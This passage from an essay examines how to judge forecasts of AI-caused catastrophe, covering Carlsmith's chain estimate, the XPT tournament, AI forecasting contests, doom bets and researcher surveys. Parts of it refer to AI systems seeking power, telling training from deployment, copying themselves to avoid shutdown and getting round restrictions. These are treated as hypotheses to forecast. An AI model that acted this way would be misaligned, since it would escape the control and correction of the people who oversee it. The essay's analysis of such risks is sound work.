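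Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, objects to numerical forecasts on political grounds. He compares AI forecasters with the makers of World3, a 1970s computer simulation that gave charts and figures to warnings of overpopulation and collapse. Following the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls such tools "technologies of hubris", he argues that they turn a decision affecting everyone into a technical matter on which only approved experts may speak. This objection applies more to elaborate models than to Hubinger's 10%, since anybody can answer a guess with another guess. Recht also calls scenarios like *AI 2027*, a well-known story of a rapid advance to superintelligence, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with vast resources want to build. Even if he is right, a well-funded plan is also evidence about what will exist in a few years, though it is much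 weaker evidence about whether the result will kill anyone.

Harford also objects that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, setting a deadline and waiting, is unsatisfactory when they predict that everyone will die. He adds that a forecast can be accurate but useless. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never seriously asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Harford suspects that trading p(doom) figures is a similar distraction from working out what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

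Scenarios and probabilities do different jobs, though, so forecasters can use both. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that they complement each other, and that probabilities make people accountable by showing who is consistently right about AI progress. Hickman works at the forecasting site Metaculus, so this is partly a defence of the employer's product. The argument is good for capability forecasts, but it doesn't answer Harford's first objection, because someone can be right about AI progress for years and still be wrong about extinction.

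### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of the sceptical case two years before the September panic. They object to governments using forecasts of AI risk, particularly to justify burdensome restrictions such as limits on the open release of AI models. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private companies. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so the forecaster must be able to provide one. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic, and reject each for extinction by AI.

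Counting past cases works for car insurance because next year's accidents will resemble last year's. Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable reference class for extinction by AI, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can deduce a probability from a theory without a record of similar events. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of six busts for a hidden jewel. In real life, scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often much larger ones will happen. There is no accepted theory for making a similar estimate about AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI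 would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if they are right, we can't infer the chance of losing control of AI from their estimates.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which outsiders could trust if the forecaster had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event so different, and that habitually overestimating the probability of rare disasters would barely affect a forecaster's score under standard scoring methods.

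Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment. Extinction forecasters can't discover such a bias by checking their results, as election forecasters could after a few elections. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that estimates could be too low for other reasons, but they set those reasons aside because they think the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

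A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of either claim. Their rule about the burden of proof doesn't fully solve this problem, because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

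Decisions also imply probabilities, even when nobody states any. Suppose a flood would cost a town $50 million and a wall that would certainly stop it costs $1 million. If money is all that matters, the wall is worth building when the chance of a flood is above 2%. A council that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would look for measures that help across a range of estimates, such as, in the town's case, cheap drains. This is sensible advice, but the range has to include the high estimates too, and the drains may not handle a serious flood.

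The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. He nonetheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, reasoning that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation uses an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk instead of a p(doom), but that estimate rests on intuition just as much as a p(doom) does. The same reasoning would also justify too many projects, because a cut of one in a million would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation, and nobody could tell whether a project had achieved it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance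 of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

### What tournament evidence can support

The best evidence that intuitive numbers contain information comes from the tournaments that identified the superforecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They sorted the forecasts into broad categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three equal categories, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If the finer differences had been noise, this rounding would not have worsened the scores.

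Grouping forecasts into two categories made scores 31% worse on average, and grouping them into three made scores 12% worse. The loss was much larger for superforecasters, whose scores with three categories were 236% worse on average and 55% worse on the median question. With the seven verbal categories that US intelligence agencies now recommend, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", scores worsened by an average of only 0.7% for all forecasters and 6.1% for superforecasters.

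Friedman and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether this holds for forecasts that run for several years. Every question had an answer within the life of the project, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed.

The result is also weakest at low probabilities, where it matters most for AI. When the researchers used seven equal categories, everything from 0 to 14% became about 7%. That rounding would erase the difference between Hubinger's 10% and LEAP's 0.3%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding in this lowest category made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Superforecasters lost accuracy there, by 32% at the median, so part of their skill was knowing when an event was close to impossible, on questions that mostly closed within months.

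In the same study, an hour of randomly assigned training helped people make finer distinctions, and so did working in a team. People who answered more questions also did better, though this may partly be because more answers make small differences easier to detect. Education and numeracy hardly mattered. People can practise forecasting elections and currency crises in this way, but nobody has had such practice with human extinction. The study is a good reason to prefer "30%" to "a fair chance", but it doesn't show that the difference between one person's 5% and another's 10% for an AI catastrophe means anything.

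### Multiplying the steps

A chain estimate at least shows more of the reasoning. The best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates in six steps the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone. The steps concern systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The table gives his numbers and two alternative sets for comparison.

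| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Carlsmith | Lower set | Higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
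| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.6% | 16.0% |

No number in the alternative sets is more than 15 percentage points from Carlsmith's, a difference that would seem minor on any single step. The final answers still differ by a factor of ten, because six small differences in the same direction compound when the steps are multiplied. Carlsmith found his own numbers similarly unstable. His low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

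Each of the six numbers is an intuitive probability, so the critics' objections still apply to a chain. But a chain does help people find which step they disagree on, and they can then look for evidence about it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) helped with this by restating Carlsmith's premises as separate claims. One, which researchers can test, was that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

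A common error in such calculations is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose three steps all depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. There is a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each step is 90% likely. If it is easy, each is 10% likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, almost three times as high. If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second should rise to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third should rise to 89%. Carlsmith did make each number conditional on the earlier steps, but he warns that people find it difficult to imagine fully what they would believe if those steps had happened, and so may set the later numbers too low.

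Another error is to forget that the same disaster can happen in ways the chain of steps doesn't cover. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six steps. He leaves out other kinds of disaster, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. If a chain gives 5% for one route, and two other independent routes have a 4% chance each, the chance of at least one disaster is 12.4%.

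Both errors make the answer too low, and so can adding steps. People seldom give any step more than 90%, so multiplying many steps together gives a low probability almost whatever the subject. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, give 11%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by regrouping his argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to his first answer. Using too few steps is also a risk, since someone making a single overall judgement can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also suspected that his own estimate was biased upward, because most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

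Uncertainty about the steps can also lead people to report the wrong summary figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a range of values for each step in a chain, got a best estimate of about 1.6%, and argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty is very wide. On this view, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, the low figure can be a poor forecast, because the overall probability of disaster is an average across all the possibilities. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 60%, the risk is probably low, but the overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, most of which comes from the less likely possibility.

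In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. We can tell from the individual steps that faster AI progress can't easily explain the whole revision. If we raise the first step from 65% to 100%, so that the dangerous systems are certain to be feasible by 2070, the product only reaches 7.9%. Making the incentives certain as well gives 9.9%. So he probably also became more pessimistic about alignment or about people's ability to recover from failures, or made a larger allowance for other routes.

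### Questions to put to the forecaster

It helps to ask first what would make the forecaster halve the number. A forecaster who multiplied a chain of probabilities can answer exactly. Carlsmith's original estimate, for example, halves if the chance that power-seeking grows into a complete loss of human power falls from 40% to 20%. Someone with an intuitive probability can still name an event, such as two years in which AI agents work unsupervised without trying to get round restrictions. A forecaster who can't think of anything probably didn't base the number on much evidence. The organisers of the 2022 tournament reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

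Some forecasters give a range instead of a single number. Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI in 2023, said that year that his p(doom) moved between 5% and 50%. For an event that can happen only once, such a range describes how unsettled the forecaster is. A narrower range, like Dario Amodei's 10 to 25%, may mean that he has better evidence or only that he is more confident. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so readers who repeat it as "10%" are quoting only its lower limit.

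The number should also fit the same person's forecasts for other events and deadlines. Wright notes that Hubinger once put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Hubinger may not have changed his mind since then, even though his September figure of more than 10% seems dramatically lower. An existential catastrophe can leave people alive, the quoted phrase has no deadline, and 80% is itself more than 10%, so only Hubinger can say whether his view changed.

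The last question is who benefits from the forecast. In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling", which he called self-serving and harmful to the public's mental health. When Wright discussed the accusation in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Wright concedes that a company gains nothing by frightening people into a boycott. In his account, it benefits by making superintelligence seem immensely powerful and inevitable, and then presenting itself as the only company that can be trusted to build it. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied, with an expletive, that he and his colleagues were "just" scared.

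Coxon's conduct fits the marketing theory badly. Forlini, citing Axios, reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before a stock market listing that could have made them worth millions of dollars. He may have gained in reputation, but at a high financial cost. Employees who kept their shares have mixed incentives, because talk of an all-powerful technology might raise the share price, while a warning that leads to strict regulation could lower it. People who doubt the danger can also have motives, such as wanting to sell or use AI without new rules.

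A forecaster's motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, and they matter most when trust in the forecaster is the only support for a number. They can't show whether the number is too high or too low. Coxon gave up his shares, which is good evidence that he means what he says, but sincere people are often wrong.

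## What a track record can show about a forecast of disaster

Sincere people are often wrong, so it makes sense to look for forecasters whose earlier predictions came true. This works well for weather forecasts but badly for forecasts of human extinction, which has never happened.

### What a quiet 2030 would prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability the first forecaster gave to that outcome, divided by the probability the second gave.

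Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 10%, Ben puts it at 1%, and no catastrophe happens. Ben gave that outcome a 99% chance and Ann gave it 90%, so the evidence favours Ben by a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Ben only slightly more, 52% to 48%. For the evidence to favour Ben ten to one, it would take about 24 independent questions like this, all without a catastrophe, because 1.1 to the power of 24 is about 10. If Ann and Ben instead repeated their forecasts for every later four-year period, reaching that ratio would take almost a century.

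Jurkovic's 50% and the LEAP experts' 0.3% are much further apart, but getting through 2030 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle their disagreement either. Suppose for simplicity that both forecasts are about the same event and that no slowdown voids Jurkovic's. A reader who trusts them equally should start with a probability of catastrophe of about 25%. The panel's forecast makes no catastrophe about twice as likely as Jurkovic's does (99.7% against 50%), so if none happens, the reader should now give about one third of their trust to Jurkovic and two thirds to the panel. If both would give the same figures again for the next four years, the reader's new forecast should still be about 17%.

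A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring Jurkovic by 167 to one (50 ÷ 0.3). Survivors could use it to judge the panel's forecast, but an extinction would leave nobody to do so. Anyone who checks old forecasts of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, whether the danger was tiny or as high as one in two. This weakens Shendruk's point about religious prophecies of the end of the world, because no list of them could include a correct one.

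### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Forecasters can build a track record on ordinary questions, but that record may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast extinction. Tetlock's tournaments identified the superforecasters, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

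The Forecasting Research Institute tested the connection in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In four stages, they worked in teams to refine their individual forecasts and written reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasoning. The table gives the medians that Rose Hadshar reported with the institute, and two figures for all experts from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

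| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
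| The same | Experts in all fields | – | – | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive, from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The same | Experts in all fields | – | – | 6% |

The 6% and 1% in the last two rows are forecasts of extinction from any cause. The figures for AI alone are 3% and 0.38%.

The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, close to the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026. But the LEAP forecast covered a much shorter period, so it implies a yearly risk at least 50% higher. The two panels had different members, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became more worried.

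Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a small part of the gap between the groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among AI experts. With it, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among the superforecasters who answered and 6% among the experts who did. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up question didn't name AI as the cause of extinction.

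In the teams' written reasons, those who gave low figures also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI might invent new ways of killing, and would need to succeed only once.

Four months of discussion did little to bring the two sides together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suspect participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because they had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

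In comments under the institute's announcement, participants offered more ordinary explanations. One said that teammates, mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details of the question. Other comments pointed to a problem with the sample. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part may therefore have been more worried about AI than experts in general.

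### The score so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

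Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so someone who always predicted "no change" could get a good score. That score would not show that the person could recognise a real danger. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend.

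Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three standard benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
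| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each of these results favours the experts by more than a quiet 2030 would favour Ben or the LEAP panel. But the four results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced them all. Together they are therefore much weaker evidence than the ratio of about 65 to one we would get by multiplying their individual ratios. They are also evidence about capability rather than danger.

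The forecasters didn't always underestimate technological progress. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The experts, who did better on AI, made the larger errors on both questions.

The organisers also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so a reader can't use these scores to choose between the two camps.

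More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would barely favour the superforecasters.

### AI forecasters, and forecasts about AI

In 2026 AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July results from the institute's benchmark, which draws questions from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions from the platforms. The institute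 last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes how much this shows. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to answer from records, and suggests that some systems may largely copy market prices. Superforecasters had been the most optimistic group about this kind of progress. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast in an earlier survey was that AI would beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

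A direct contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares the Cup's results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

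These contests are a good reason to consult AI models about next month's election, but they don't validate AIRO's 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, because no model has a record on such questions either. The models may also be weak at conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the models had improved but were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

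Alexander also argues that AI progress is a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work well elsewhere keep failing. He writes that top forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year, but it has since solved one.

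Some experts who spoke to Alexander see no anomaly, because good forecasters using sound methods can still be wrong. If the XPT's four benchmark results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But if a single surprise caused all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. A forecaster could be that unlucky once, but luck is a less plausible explanation when the errors point in the same direction year after year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters' predictions were again among the furthest behind actual progress over the following 18 months.

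People with good records on AI capability may have worse records on how society responds to it. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the next five years did well on technology but mostly failed on politics and culture. For example, Kokotajlo expected a big surge in AI propaganda and later said he had basically got this wrong. Whether AI causes a disaster depends partly on how governments and the public respond to it, so even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results covers only part of the question.

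### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

The XPT's organisers needed a way to reward good forecasts on questions that won't be answered until after 2030, without waiting decades. They used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecast, predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and score higher the closer those predictions are. The idea is that someone who understands the arguments well should also be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. There is evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades.

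The forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, but among the top fifth it was 3%. For extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.24%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared mistake, because if a group underestimates AI progress, the best score goes to the person who predicts that underestimate most accurately.

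### Near-term questions that should divide the camps

Another approach is to look for events before 2030 that people on each side expect to change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

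For each proposed question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would then think the catastrophe was. Suppose the question is whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. A worried expert might give a "yes" a 60% chance, and say that it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, while a "no" would lower it to 12.5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 20%. A sceptic might give a "yes" a 1% chance and say that it would raise their probability of catastrophe to 5%. A "no" would then shrink the gap between them from about 20 points to about 12, while a "yes" would leave it at 20, because both would become more worried.

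The institute expected one of the best real questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups, and neither group moved much towards the other during the project. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people weigh specific arguments about AI against the general rule that extraordinary disasters rarely happen, and no single test result is likely to settle that.

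The groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. The sceptics' median was a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group's was 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted this as one of the project's most surprising results. Many of the sceptics evidently think AI could cause a disaster but expect it to take much longer, so reaching 2030 without one would fit their view and wouldn't show that AI is safe.

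Better questions can help somewhat. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to collect 75 questions whose answers would change their views about AI risk. Those with answers due in 2030 were about nine times as informative as questions taken from existing forecasting platforms. Such questions can show whether people revise their forecasts as they promised, but not whether the promised revision was the right size.

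### Bets on the end of the world

Bets make people pay for being wrong, but someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken over the world or killed most people.

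Without interest, these terms imply even odds, since Caplan gives up $100 for a chance at $200 and breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%. But Caplan could have invested the money for 13 years instead. If the investment earned a yearly return of r after inflation, the chance of doom at which he breaks even would be

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

At a return of 2%, this is about 35%. At 5.5%, it falls to zero, because investing the money would double it anyway. Caplan therefore described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

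Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan doesn't show that he put the chance of doom above 35%. He commented under Caplan's post that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from a loan, and thought it made sense mainly as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record. Other readers pointed out that Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to repay him.

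The terms of a second bet are harder to explain as an ordinary loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world survives until the same date. Because that is less than four years away, Colburn is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation. Someone who could invest at 2% above inflation would need to put the chance of doom at about 46% or more to expect to gain from this deal. Colburn may really believe that, but $250 is also a small price for publicising a warning.

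One of Yudkowsky's older bets comes closer than his bet with Caplan to testing whether superintelligence would be deadly. A reader of Caplan's post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10 but loses his bet with Caplan.

People can bet more easily on an outcome that leaves both sides alive. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US economic output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) imply a probability of 20% (60 ÷ 300), so if both sides are betting only for money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance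 is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The result, which will be known by 2034, will help show how much AI has changed the economy, but an economy can grow that fast with or without a later catastrophe.

### What interest rates can reveal

Caplan also objects that people who expect AI to kill everyone don't behave as if they believed it. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. The same reasoning applies to whole markets. If investors expected the world to end soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both would push interest rates up. Expecting AI to make everyone rich would have a similar effect, because people who will be much wealthier later have less need to save now. A standard approximation from economics puts these together:

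real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of disaster + θ × growth,

where θ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they become richer.

A lender who accepted the 15.6% yearly risk implied by Jurkovic's forecast, and who thought repayment would be worthless after a disaster, would need a return of about 18.5% a year above inflation to break even (1 ÷ 0.844 = 1.185). No rich country's government pays close to that, which is good evidence that investors as a group don't share his view. Interest rates are much weaker evidence about lower forecasts. Hubinger's 10% over ten years would add only about one percentage point to the required return, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 would add less than a tenth of a point. Government deficits and central banks can easily move rates by more than that.

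Caplan's complaint about borrowing has the same limit. Someone who gives a 1% yearly chance of extinction gains little by taking out an expensive loan, because they will probably have to repay it. The complaint is stronger against people who say 50%, but banks won't lend large sums without security, and many of them would rather spend their time trying to prevent the disaster than enjoy a few years of luxury.

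Investors also have limited reason to correct a market that underestimates the danger. Someone who correctly bets on extinction in 2030 won't be alive to use the winnings. They can profit earlier by betting against government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise, but only if other investors become frightened before then. Like reciprocal scoring, that trade rewards people for predicting what others will believe.

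## How AI forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

People can check forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs within a few years. Most people who have made such forecasts since 2016 underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Forecasts that overestimated the pace came mainly from company executives and enthusiasts, and were usually about jobs or the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Few people have made checkable forecasts of harm, so there is little track record on it.

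### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of forecasts, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and concluded that they had judged the overall pace "just right".

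The surveys' longer-range forecasts have been less steady. They concern high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers in the 2022 survey expected a 50% chance of this by 2060, while those in the 2023 survey expected the same chance by 2047. Nobody can check either date yet, but an estimate that moves 13 years in one year can't be very precise. Some of the change may reflect who answered, since the 2023 organisers recruited from six conferences instead of two and got about four times as many participants. Researchers also gave substantially different answers when the organisers framed the question differently.

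The published date also depends on the analysis. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gives three years paired with probabilities, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

### Forecasts for 2025

The most complete test so far is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which asked people around the end of 2024 to make forecasts for 2025. Everyone answered the same questions, and every deadline has passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Few of the 421 participants had worked in AI for more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to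 something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their views were much closer to those of the researchers who raised the alarm in 2026 than to those of LEAP's experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
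| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The participants were close on most of these, slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suspects the Cybench forecasts were too low because some participants didn't extend the existing trend and many expected companies not to report high scores on a test of hacking.

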